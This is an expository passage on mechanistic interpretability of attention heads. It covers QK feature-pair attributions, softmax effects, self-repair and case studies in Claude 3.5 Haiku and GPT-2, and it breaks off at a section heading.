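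The 99.9% figure makes the heads look more selective than they are. Between 80% and 95% of the features in these dictionaries never activated, so removing their pairs had no effect. Among the features that did activate, the mask removed 80–90% of pairs.

Some of the surviving pairs make sense. In the name-moving heads, several query features pair with the same key feature for names. One of these query features is active on titles that should precede a name. The researchers also found a query feature that is active very often and directs several heads to the special token at the start of the text, where attending may do little. A nearly permanent preference can therefore come from a feature that is almost always active, as well as from the bias term. But many other features and pairs remained opaque.

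Kamath and colleagues' expansion is narrower than this, because it explains one score on one prompt and doesn't list the pairs that matter in general. But its terms add up exactly to that score, and the error terms show how much of it the feature pairs leave out.

Kamath and colleagues mainly added a systematic way to decide which scores to explain. Ge and colleagues studied heads already known from earlier manual work on the task, whereas head loadings can pick out heads on a prompt that nobody has studied before. Kamath and colleagues also applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model than GPT-2, and tested some of the pairs directly. They changed a feature only where it entered the QK circuits of selected heads, without changing what those heads copied, and measured how the attention patterns and the model's answer changed.

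## From scores to attention weights

Splitting an attention score into pairs of query and key features explains the score, but the score alone doesn't determine how much a head attends to a token. A score of 2.0 can give a token nearly all of the head's attention or hardly any, depending on the scores of the other tokens. To explain why a head attended to "Sally", we also need to know why it didn't attend to other tokens instead.

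Take head A again, whose score for "Sally" at the second "Aunt" is 2.0. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the head can attend to only one other token, a rival with a score of 0.61. The softmax then gives "Sally" a weight of

$$\frac{e^{2.0}}{e^{2.0} + e^{0.61}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.0 - 0.61)}} = 0.80$$

The second form shows that the weight depends only on the gap between the two scores, here 1.39.

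### Only differences between scores matter

Like the key-bias terms, any term equal at every key position doesn't affect where a head attends, because it multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by the same factor. Suppose a feature for English text is equally active on both tokens and adds 3.0 to both scores. This term is twice as large as the aunt-or-uncle match, but the weight on "Sally" is still 0.80.

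One remedy is to subtract from each score the average of all the scores for the same query. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) studies scores centred in this way. Centring leaves the softmax weights unchanged and makes the scores for each query sum to zero. The same subtraction works on each term separately. The 3.0 for English text becomes zero at both tokens. The aunt-or-uncle match, which adds 1.5 at "Sally" and nothing at the rival token, becomes +0.75 and −0.75.

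A token can also receive most of the attention because something lowered the other tokens' scores. Suppose "Sally" and the other token both had scores of 2.0, and a pair of features then lowered the other token's score to 0.61. The weight on "Sally" would rise from 0.50 to 0.80, although its own score and every term in it stayed the same, so the terms for "Sally" would not explain the increase.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their method gives the terms at every key position, including the negative ones, and they found some interesting cases of suppression. But they have no automatic way to pick out the suppressing terms that matter, so someone has to look for them by hand. In a text of a thousand tokens, there are hundreds of other tokens to check for each one the head attends to, and each has its own long list of feature pairs.

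The first token of the text always competes with the others for attention, and many heads give it a large share. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In one head of the small language model LLaMA-3.2-1B, Lee found that the first token's score was on average about 6.1 above the mean score for the query. At that gap, a token with an average score gets about 1/450 of the first token's weight. Adding 1.5 to its score would raise this only to about 1/100, so a match that would decide between two tokens with similar scores can be irrelevant when a sink dominates.

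### Removing one term

Now remove the aunt-or-uncle pair's 1.5 from the score for "Sally" and leave everything else alone. The score falls to 0.5, slightly below the rival's, and the weight falls from 0.80 to 0.47. The edge that head A carried from a "Sally" feature to a later target was 2.4. It becomes

$$2 \times 0.47 \times 1.5 = 1.42$$

(The 1.5 in this formula is the OV product from the earlier example, which happens to equal the term we removed.) The edge shrinks by about two-fifths, even though the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Aunt" has no edge to the target through this head, which copies nothing from that token. With frozen attention, the removal would have had no effect.

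Removing the whole feature from the query, rather than just one of its pairs, lowers the score for "Sally" by the feature's marginal of 1.2, but it may also change the rival's score. If the feature contributed nothing to the rival's score, the weight on "Sally" would fall to 0.55. If it also contributed 1.2 there, both scores would fall equally and the weight would stay at 0.80. We therefore need the feature's marginals at all the key positions to predict the change in attention.

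The effect on the target also depends on where the lost attention goes. If the rival contains nothing that affects the target, the target loses the full 0.98. But if the rival is another mention of "Sally" with the same content, its edge to the target grows by as much as the first mention's edge shrinks, and the target's total input doesn't change.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores shifts its attention to the other token, so the output remains 1. Removing both shifts all the attention to the third token, and the output drops to 0. Among the most influential 1% of attention weights in several language models, they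 found such cases for every input, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing causes one at a time can therefore make an important cause look irrelevant.

### Why gradients and removals disagree

Recomputing the softmax for every possible removal takes time, so many methods use the gradient instead. If $A$ is a token's attention weight, its derivative with respect to the token's own score is $A(1-A)$. For "Sally" this is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Multiplying by the 1.5 removed from the score predicts a drop of 0.24, but the true drop is 0.33. The prediction is too small because the derivative is the slope at the starting point, and the slope gets steeper as the weight falls towards 0.50.

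The error is relatively larger when the head starts out more certain. The table compares the original gap of 1.39 with a gap of 4:

| Gap between scores | Weight on "Sally" | Weight after removing 1.5 | True drop | Gradient's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.058 | 0.026 |

At a gap of 4, the softmax is close to saturated, and the gradient captures less than half of the true effect. The gradient also underestimates the effect when a token's weight is near zero. Raising a weight from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 4.6 more points of score, but extrapolating from the gradient at 0.01 gives a weight of only about 0.06 for the same increase.

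Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied a method that uses gradients to estimate what would happen if a component had its value from another prompt. In Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, the method ranked many queries and keys far too low, and saturated attention appeared to be the main reason. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and using the gradient only for what happens after that. Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

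Even with an exact softmax, removing terms one at a time can understate their combined effect because the softmax saturates. Suppose three separate terms each add 1.5 to the score for "Sally" when the gap is 4. Removing any one of them lowers the attention weight by 0.058, so the three individual effects sum to about 0.17. Removing all three makes the gap −0.5 and lowers the weight by 0.60. Each term looks unimportant on its own because the other two are enough to keep most of the head's attention on "Sally".

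The gradient also misses self-repair. Write $g_j$ for what the target would receive if the head attended only to token $j$. Edin and colleagues show that the target's input changes with the score of token $j$ at the rate

$$A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If all the tokens with substantial weights have similar content, every difference $g_j - g_k$ between them is near zero, and so is the gradient. To estimate the effect of changing several scores together, Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax when they compute gradients, which gives tokens with different content more influence. Their full method had the best average score on a benchmark for finding circuits, 2.13 against 1.56 for the next-best method with results on every task. But it also includes two other changes to the gradients, and in a separate test, leaving out either of those usually made the results worse than leaving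 out the flattened softmax did. The benchmark result is therefore only weak evidence that self-repair was the reason earlier methods scored lower.

The softmax can also make an intervention look too effective, because a large enough push can shift attention that would not normally move. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared copying the whole internal state at a position from one run of a model to another with copying only a single direction, trained to change the answer. At most sites, the trained direction had a larger effect than the whole state, and it sometimes had an effect where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of the trained direction's effect passed through changed attention weights. So even if steering a feature strongly moves a head's attention, the feature may not have directed that head in the original run.

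### Relative attention

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) of Boston University present a method based on the comparison between tokens. They look for the low-dimensional signals that earlier components write into the residual stream and that make a head attend to a particular token. They try to find the smallest set of components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to that token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

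They replace the softmax with a simpler quantity, relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. For a query that can attend to $n$ positions, it is

$$r_{qk} = s_{qk} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq k} s_{qj}$$

For "Sally" this is 2.0 − 0.61 = 1.39. Terms that add the same amount to every token's score cancel, and lowering one token's score raises the relative attention of the others. Relative attention is positive whenever a token gets more than an equal share of the attention. It is also linear in the scores, so it can be divided exactly among the causes of those scores.

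Franco and Crovella don't use sparse autoencoders for this division. They use the singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Applied to a head's QK circuit, it gives

$$s_{qk} = \sum_i (x_q \cdot u_i)\,\sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot x_k)$$

Each term pairs a direction at the query, $u_i$, with one at the key, $v_i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pairing. An earlier paper, *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024), found that only a few of these terms account for a typical attention score when GPT-2 small does indirect object identification. Franco and Crovella keep the smallest set of terms that adds up to the relative attention, and then the smallest set of earlier components that supplies them. Tracing back from head to head this way gives a circuit for one prompt from a single run of the model.

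The method also found signals that control attention sinks. On the same task, these signals were in the key tokens in GPT-2 and in the query tokens in Gemma-2 2B. An explanation of why a head ignores most of the text may therefore have to start from either the query tokens or the key tokens.

Relative attention counts all rivals equally, but those with low scores have little effect on the softmax. Suppose "Sally" and one rival both have scores of 2, and eight other tokens have scores of −8. If the eight scores rise to −4, the relative attention of "Sally" drops from 8.9 to 5.3, but its attention weight barely changes, from 0.500 to 0.495. Relative attention would therefore give a lot of credit to a component that had lowered those eight scores from −4 to −8, even though the component had almost no effect on the weight.

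### Removing signals until the head looks away

The successor to this method, ACC++, works with the true attention weight. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced it partly because the linear substitute had put spurious components into the circuits. For a head that attends from one token to another, the method works as follows:

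1. List the candidate signals. Each is what one earlier component writes in one singular direction.
2. Calculate how much each candidate contributes to the score of every key position, not only the one with the high weight.
3. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

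The ranking uses integrated gradients, here averaged along a path that scales all the scores up from zero to their actual values. If candidate $i$ contributes $c_{ij}$ to the score of position $j$, its estimated effect on the weight of position $k$ is

$$\int_0^1 A_k(t)\Big(c_{ik} - \sum_j A_j(t)\,c_{ij}\Big)\,dt$$

where $A_j(t)$ is the weight of position $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The bracket compares what the candidate contributes at position $k$ with its weighted average contribution over all positions. It is zero for a candidate that raises all scores equally, and positive for one that only lowers a rival's.

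For the aunt-or-uncle term, this formula gives 0.32, much closer than the gradient's 0.24 to the true drop of 0.33. But at a gap of 4, it gives 0.18, while removing the term lowers the weight by only 0.058. The formula divides the whole rise in the weight, from 0.50 when all scores are zero to 0.98, among the terms, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single removal. That seems acceptable for a ranking, since the method then removes candidates together and checks the real weight. Removing them together also helps when any one of several signals would be enough to hold the head's attention.

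The threshold depends on the number of available tokens. For indirect object identification, Franco and colleagues set it at 2.5 times an equal share of attention, so a query with 20 available tokens has a threshold of 0.125. The method searches separately for signals to remove from the query and from the keys. On the key side, it removes a candidate signal from all key positions at once, so it can account for competition between the positions.

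On indirect object identification, the average number of edges in the resulting circuits fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small, while the circuits agreed with those from earlier research about as well as before. Most signals used only one singular direction. Removing or boosting the signals changed the models' performance on the task much more than doing the same to random signals. This is useful evidence that the signals affect the answer, since the selection procedure only guarantees an effect on attention. A head's attention can shift to another token with the same content without changing the answer.

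A language model also wrote a short description of each signal, and a signal counted as interpretable if the description fitted its strongest examples better than it fitted random text. This was true of 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The standard is fairly low, since a vague description could meet it.

The signals a name mover in GPT-2 uses to find the correct name depend on whether that name comes first or second. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the automatic description calls the second item in a parallel pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the name mover, head 9 in layer 9, then attends from "to" to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel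 gave a snack to", that signal doesn't help, so the same name mover relies on more general cues about parallel structure.

Across many prompts, GPT-2's circuits fell cleanly into two groups according to the order of the names. It is reassuring that this fits what Ge and colleagues found on two prompts with a very different method, sparse autoencoders. In Pythia-160M, however, the circuits grouped mainly by the wording of the sentence. In the multilingual model mGPT, they grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so translations of a prompt shared some signals but not all.

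ACC++ and frozen attribution graphs each leave out a different part of the computation. ACC++ can identify an MLP layer as the source of a signal, but it doesn't trace what made the MLP produce that signal.

### Measuring how much a component spreads the scores

A simpler approach, used in *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026), is to calculate the standard deviation of an earlier component's contributions to a head's scores across key positions. A component that adds 5 to every score has a standard deviation of zero. One that adds 1.5 at "Sally" and nothing at the rival has a standard deviation of 0.75, and so does one that only lowers the rival's score by 1.5. The measure therefore detects both attraction and suppression but doesn't distinguish between them.

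The researchers tested whether components that spread the scores more are more important to the model. They added up each component's values over all later heads and query positions in 1,000 sentences, then removed the component from the input of all later attention layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They ran a similar test for MLP layers, using the size of each component's contribution to the neurons' inputs.

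They made 156 such removals in Pythia-6.9B. Among components in the same layer, the Spearman correlation between the measure and the damage was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. Across layers, the correlations were 0.76 for attention and 0.87 for MLPs. The comparison within layers is stricter, because early components have more later layers to influence. In four smaller Pythia models, the correlations within layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 for attention and from 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

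These are strong correlations, but the attention test doesn't isolate attention patterns. Removing a component from an attention layer's input changes the values as well as the queries and keys, so some of the damage comes from changes in what the heads copy. The measure also has the same flaw as relative attention, because it counts differences between tokens that would get almost no attention anyway. It seems better suited to finding components that matter in general than to explaining why a head attended to "Sally" on one prompt.

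Chen and colleagues also trace individual predictions by following each head's query, key and value inputs back separately. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the heads that suppress the repeated name were typically the strongest influence on the name movers' queries, but ranked only around tenth for their keys, among heads after the first layer. This difference, which a frozen graph can't show, matches earlier experiments that altered those connections directly.

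However, the tracing gives the queries, keys and values a third of the credit each, rather than calculating how much each mattered. It also divides credit for a score according to its raw terms, so a contribution that is equal at every key position can still receive some. This may partly explain why components in the first layer got high credit on every prompt, whether or not it contained a repeated name. On matched prompts with three different names, the components known to matter for the task appeared much less often in the traces, while those in the first layer hardly changed.

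## Circuits found in Claude 3.5 Haiku once attention was explained

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings and QK attributions to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to several prompts. For two of them, about Aunt Sally and the end of World War II, the frozen graph had mostly traced the answer to where it appeared earlier in the prompt. In the others, the model has to give an antonym in French or judge whether a statement is true.

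For each circuit, the researchers found the attention heads that carried the important edges, identified the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to the attention scores, then steered some of those features to see whether the model's answer changed.

### What the interventions change

Steering a feature means scaling it or adding it during a run of the model. In most of these tests, the researchers steered features only where they entered the QK circuits of selected heads, so the content those heads copied stayed the same. If a key-side feature has marginal $m_j$ and we multiply the feature by $\alpha$, the score becomes (ignoring normalisation)

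$$s' = s + (\alpha - 1)\,m_j$$

In the invented example for head A, the score for "Sally" was 2.0, the rival's score was 0.61, and the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" had a marginal of 1.6. Removing the feature ($\alpha = 0$) lowers the score to 0.4 and the attention weight from 0.80 to 0.45. Reversing it ($\alpha = -1$) lowers the score to −1.2 and the weight to 0.14.

These tests are more demanding than the ones with frozen attention because attention can change in response to the steering. But strong enough steering will almost certainly shift a steered head's attention, so the effect on the model's answer is the informative result.

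The evidence in all four studies also has limits. Each study covers one or two prompts in one model. The researchers chose the heads by their loadings on the same prompt, tried a range of steering strengths, and mostly report which answer ranked first. Successful steering therefore shows that a mechanism can control the answer on that prompt, but not how often Haiku relies on it. Kamath and colleagues warn that their names for heads describe roles on the prompt studied, and they expect the same heads to do other things on other prompts.

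### Induction: finding Aunt Sally's name

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". To do this, it must record at the earlier "Sally" that this is an aunt's name, then find that record from the second "Aunt".

A small group of heads handles the first step by attending from "Sally" back to the "Aunt" before it. Kamath and colleagues found that the scores of these heads came mostly from a match in content between "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding a name" features on the key side, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads then carried information from "Aunt" into features at "Sally" that mark it as an aunt's name. In the usual account of induction, this step is instead done by a head that attends to the preceding token whatever it is.

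In the second step, another small set of heads attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copies the name. Their QK circuits combine a general preference for names with a specific match to the names of aunts and uncles. The specific match depends on the first step, because without it nothing at "Sally" would indicate whose name it was.

To test this, the researchers took roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, those with high loadings between the two tokens, and steered the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" on the key side. Haiku stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead. The failure was fairly specific, since Haiku still predicted a name after "Aunt", but not the one used in the text. However, the researchers steered the features negatively, which may also have cancelled some of the heads' general preference for names. The result is good evidence that the features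 can control the copying, but weaker evidence about how much they normally contribute.

A longer version of the prompt, with "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and "Aunt Mary" at the end, makes Haiku answer "Sue". The heads then make the two matches described earlier, one on "Mary" and one on the names of aunts and uncles. Some invented numbers show why a single match would not be enough:

| Query side | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
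|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 1.0 | 0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle | 0 | 0.8 |

If the head made only one match, each entry would be $u_i v_j$, the strength of query feature $i$ times the strength of key feature $j$. The product of the two diagonal entries would then equal the product of the other two. In the table, these products are 0.8 and 0, so its rank is at least two and no single match can produce it.

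Two matches together can identify a token more reliably than either could alone. Suppose the text had also mentioned a neighbour called Mary Jones and another aunt called Sally. "Jones" would score 1.0, "Sally" 0.8 and "Sue" 1.8, so "Sue" would get 55% of the attention among the three.

Later work on Haiku suggests that induction heads commonly match features rather than exact words. Luger and colleagues found induction heads that match aunts with uncles, words with their antonyms, and words with their translations. One head matches rhymes. Near the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream", because a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line pairs with a key feature for a newline after an "ee" sound. The head copies the newline as an ordinary induction head would, so only the matching in the QK circuit is inexact.

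### Compensation between heads

Kamath and colleagues needed to steer fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. They suspect that heads compensate for one another, which they call a hydra effect.

The freezing test shows that the other heads' attention patterns changed in response to the steering and that these changes helped preserve the answer, but it doesn't show why they changed. The later heads may be backups that do little until something fails. Or they may always respond to what the earlier heads write, so that weakening the earlier heads automatically changes what the later ones do. Research on other models has found evidence for both explanations.

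Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, favour the explanation that backup heads compensate for removed ones. GPT-2 small has three main name movers for indirect object identification, and removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57. Eight other heads make up most of the loss. Removing these backups along with the name movers does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would suggest. The researchers found the backups by comparing how much each head matters before and after the name movers are removed. When they removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the preference for the right name dropped sharply. This test closely resembles the freezing test in Haiku, but it fixes the heads' outputs as well as where they attend.

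Comparing two states can't distinguish a head that switches on from one that responds gradually, so *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) varied the disturbance in steps, from the normal signal through no signal to the opposite signal. Most of the components examined responded linearly, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded linearly, and all seven opposed the disturbed signal. On this view, the heads are counterweights that act even when nothing is wrong, and removing the signal releases them. The evidence about attention heads is limited, because the main experiments concern MLP neurons and other single directions in four larger models.

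Both accounts may be partly right. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides the repair in GPT-2 XL into two parts: heads that normally suppress copying do so less, and the remaining components contribute more to the answer. After ten heads that retrieve information from the text were removed, the second part accounted for 0.51 of the 0.97 logits recovered. When twenty or more were removed, the second part was at least twice as large as the first.

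If either kind of response works by changing attention patterns, freezing attention in Haiku would block it, so the experiment can't show which kind occurs.

### Antonyms in French

Haiku completes 'Le contraire de "petit" est "' ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The frozen graph showed features for "small" leading to features for "large", but not what turned one into the other. Anthropic's researchers had guessed that the model has "opposite heads", whose OV circuits invert the meaning of what they copy. That still wouldn't explain how such a head is active on this prompt but not every time "petit" appears.

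Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large". The features that contributed to these heads' attention scores included "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. The request for an opposite therefore affects the answer by directing attention, so the frozen graph could not show its role.

Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku began to predict "petit" and words of similar meaning, such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting the "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. The concept of smallness still reached the end of the prompt, and only the inversion was missing. If the intervention had merely damaged the model, we might expect unrelated words. The result fits the idea that these heads invert the meaning and that other routes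 carry the original one.

The experiment tests the QK side of the hypothesis more directly than the OV side. The LessWrong post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* supports the OV side with evidence from other models. It reports heads whose OV circuits map words to their opposites, such as "hot" to "cold" or "north" to "south", in models of various sizes and designs, and checks their function by removing them. Neither result shows that the heads in those models respond to a request for an opposite the way Haiku's do.

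### Multiple choice

For the question about the end of World War II, where the right answer was (B) 1945, Anthropic's researchers had proposed the following mechanism before they could test it:

1. The model copies the letter "B" to the token "1945".
2. A "correct answer" feature becomes active on "1945".
3. A feature at the end of the prompt pairs with the "correct answer" feature, so that heads attend to "1945" and copy the "B" from there.
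4. This leads later heads to attend to the "B" in the question.

The QK attributions support the third step. In a fairly small set of heads, "correct answer" features on the key side raised the attention scores. Part of the increase came from the query bias, which is the same in every context. The rest came from query features that are active when the model has to give a multiple-choice answer.

Kamath and colleagues then moved the "correct answer" feature between options, again only on the key side. Steering it down on option B's tokens made the model less likely to answer B, and adding it to the tokens of A or C shifted the answer towards that option. Each option's tokens run from its content up to the content of the next option, so they include the next option's letter. The shifts towards A and C are evidence that the steering did not just damage the model, because general damage would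 not be expected to favour whichever option the researchers had chosen.

How the model identifies 1945 as correct remains unexplained. In the graph, the "correct answer" features seem to arise from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from "end of World War 2" features in the question. But error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens, so the trace stops there.

A November 2025 follow-up from Anthropic, which the company presents as preliminary, provides the best quantitative evidence for this mechanism. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each one. They wanted to know whether the model had lost track of the right answer or was failing to select it.

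In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to that option. Their usual positive pairing was still present, but a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side now paired negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side. This negative interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs. The "refuse and redirect" feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" feature.

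Steering the "refuse and redirect" feature negatively restored accuracy to 93%, and so did steering it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. This is stronger support than a single prompt can give, and it shows the same heads combining two competing influences. The account is incomplete, though. Reducing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option did not consistently help, whereas increasing it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. (Later research found that one answer-selection head is also active on text that has nothing to do with multiple choice.)

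Other models seem to use similar signals. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) reads a model's answer from a single head by comparing the query at the last token with the keys at the end of each option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B and found that the newline after each option contains a signal for whether that option is correct.

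They also tested this signal with an intervention similar to the steering in Haiku. They swapped the contents of two options, which moved the right answer to a different letter, and then restored the original correctness signals at the two newlines. This recovered 75% of the lost logit for the original letter in Llama and 38% in Qwen, so the signal influences the answer in both models. Because they changed the whole residual stream along one direction, the effect could pass through values and MLP layers as well as keys.

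Wong and colleagues could read the winning option from the model's representations as soon as the last option ended, but they could read its letter only near the end of the prompt. Copying the early representation of the winning option from one run to another had a negligible effect, while copying it at the final token had a large effect. This is compatible with attention heads selecting the answer late, as in Haiku.

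The main objection comes from another LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, which argues that a "correct answer" feature can't be the main mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions. A token can only receive information from earlier tokens, so if the options come before the question, the model can't mark any of them as correct while reading them. Yet Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct answered 91.8% of a set of science questions correctly in this order, against 98.6% with the question first. In three combinations of Llama model and question type, nearly the same heads contributed most directly to the answer in both orders.

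The first point is sound and shows that models must have another way to answer. The second is less convincing because the same heads can use different features on different prompts, as Ge and colleagues found for GPT-2's name movers. The post acknowledges that its list of heads could not distinguish the two cases.

Prompt order can also greatly affect accuracy. In the post's results, Llama 3.1-8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% on one type of question when the options came first. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) found across many models that accuracy was over 14 percentage points higher when a context passage came before the question and options than when it came after them. They attribute this mainly to each token being able to attend only to earlier tokens. A model that benefits from marking options as it reads them would show this pattern. Models probably use such marks when they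 can and otherwise rely on something else, perhaps in the same heads.

### Checking whether a statement is true

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" if the prompt has "red" in place of "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence of the obvious mechanism, in which the model works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the question.

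The "Yes" traced back to "correct answer" features, and then to a feature for plausible properties of things. The "No" traced back to features for false statements about equalities, and then to a feature for discordant statements. One step further back, both the "plausible" and "discordant" features received strong input from nearly the same features at the "banana" token. These included generic features, such as one for nouns after descriptors, and some banana features. They varied slightly between the two prompts, but the differences didn't explain why one set produced "plausible" and the other "discordant".

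The graphs for the two prompts differed in which attention heads carried the edges. One set, called concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" on the "yellow" prompt, and a different set, called discordance heads, did so on the "red" prompt. A graph with frozen attention patterns would show similar inputs leading to opposite conclusions without showing why.

The QK attributions explain which set attends. The colour features are on the query side and the banana features on the key side, and the same pair has opposite signs in the two kinds of head:

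| Pair of features | Effect on concordance heads' scores | Effect on discordance heads' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow with banana | Positive | Negative |
| Red with banana | Negative | Positive |

The comparison takes place in the attention scores. Once a head attends to "banana", its OV circuit turns features there into the "plausible properties" feature if it is a concordance head, or the "discordant statements" feature if it is a discordance head.

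To test this, the researchers left the text of the "yellow" prompt unchanged and altered only the query inputs to both kinds of head, adding one "red" feature and steering one "yellow" feature negatively. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", and the discordance heads attended to it more. The answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate steering strengths.

Scaling up the output of even a single concordance or discordance head could also flip the answer, and combining several heads strengthened the effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering than the reverse. Kamath and colleagues suggest that concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so the model accepts it only if all of them agree but can reject it for one clear mismatch. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. Their explanation is a reasonable guess,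 but the difference in steering strength could have other causes, such as heads of one type writing larger vectors.

The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" if the 5 becomes a 6. At the token "23", a query feature for numbers that are 5 apart pairs with the feature for the second addend. With a 5, this pairing raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and with a 6 it does the opposite. Here too, the model apparently recognises that 18 and 23 are 5 apart and checks whether the second addend is 5, rather than computing the sum first. The evidence for this case is correlational, since it consists of attention patterns and feature pairs.

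There is one check that doesn't depend on a particular prompt or on the features. If $v$ is an eigenvector of a head's QK circuit $W$, with eigenvalue $\lambda$, then the same unit-length direction at the query and the key contributes

$$v^T W v = \lambda$$

to the score. A head with mostly positive eigenvalues therefore tends to attend where the two tokens have something in common, and a head with mostly negative ones tends to attend where they don't. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues skew positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. This fits a general role in detecting matches and mismatches, although it doesn't show which properties the heads can compare.

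Luger and colleagues later examined a head in Haiku that behaves much like a discordance head for places. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say all five are in one country, though one is not. In 98% of cases, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. The head's query and key matrices reverse the sign, bringing the similarity to −0.47. This is firmer evidence for the sign reversal than the banana prompts because the set of sentences is systematic, but it comes from the same model.

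Before the work on Haiku, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small open models detect errors in simple word problems in *The Validation Gap*. They found "consistency heads", which attend strongly when the digits of a calculated result match those of the final answer, and other heads that attend when they differ. Replacing the activations of six consistency heads in Qwen-2.5-1.5B with those from another prompt substantially changed the model's verdicts.

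These models, too, check answers separately from computing them. The heads compare numbers in the middle layers, before the correct sum is readable in the residual stream. If a solution contains 5 + 8 = 16 and gives 16 apples as Jane's total, the two numbers match, so the models usually accept the solution. Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly handled only about 12% of its test pairs with this kind of error. Copying information from a late layer, where the sum is available, to an early one greatly improved its accuracy.

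The open models' consistency heads compare two numbers that both appear in the text. Haiku's heads detected that bananas are not red, which requires knowledge the prompt does not supply. The open models support the separation between checking and computing beyond Haiku, but their heads may perform a much simpler check.

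## Whether an explanation from one prompt describes the head in general

A QK attribution explains one head's attention score for one pair of positions in one text. Kamath and colleagues warned that the head may do other things elsewhere. A head runs on every token of every text the model processes, and multiple-choice questions and sentences about aunts are a tiny part of that text.

A head's behavior on a narrow task can be a misleading guide to what it does in general. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, which other researchers had found to lower the logit of the right answer in narrow tasks. On ordinary web text, the head is useful. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, it attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses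 a second "love", which leaves more probability for "war". The head does the same thing in the narrow tasks, where the repeated word happens to be the right answer.

A rule that fits one task can also fail on a slightly different version of it. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that attend from the end of a multiple-choice prompt to the letter of the right answer. Three dimensions of each head's queries and keys were enough to reproduce its effect, and they seemed to encode the answer's place in the list. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the same dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so the heads were partly responding to the familiar letters.

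### Looking at a head across a dataset

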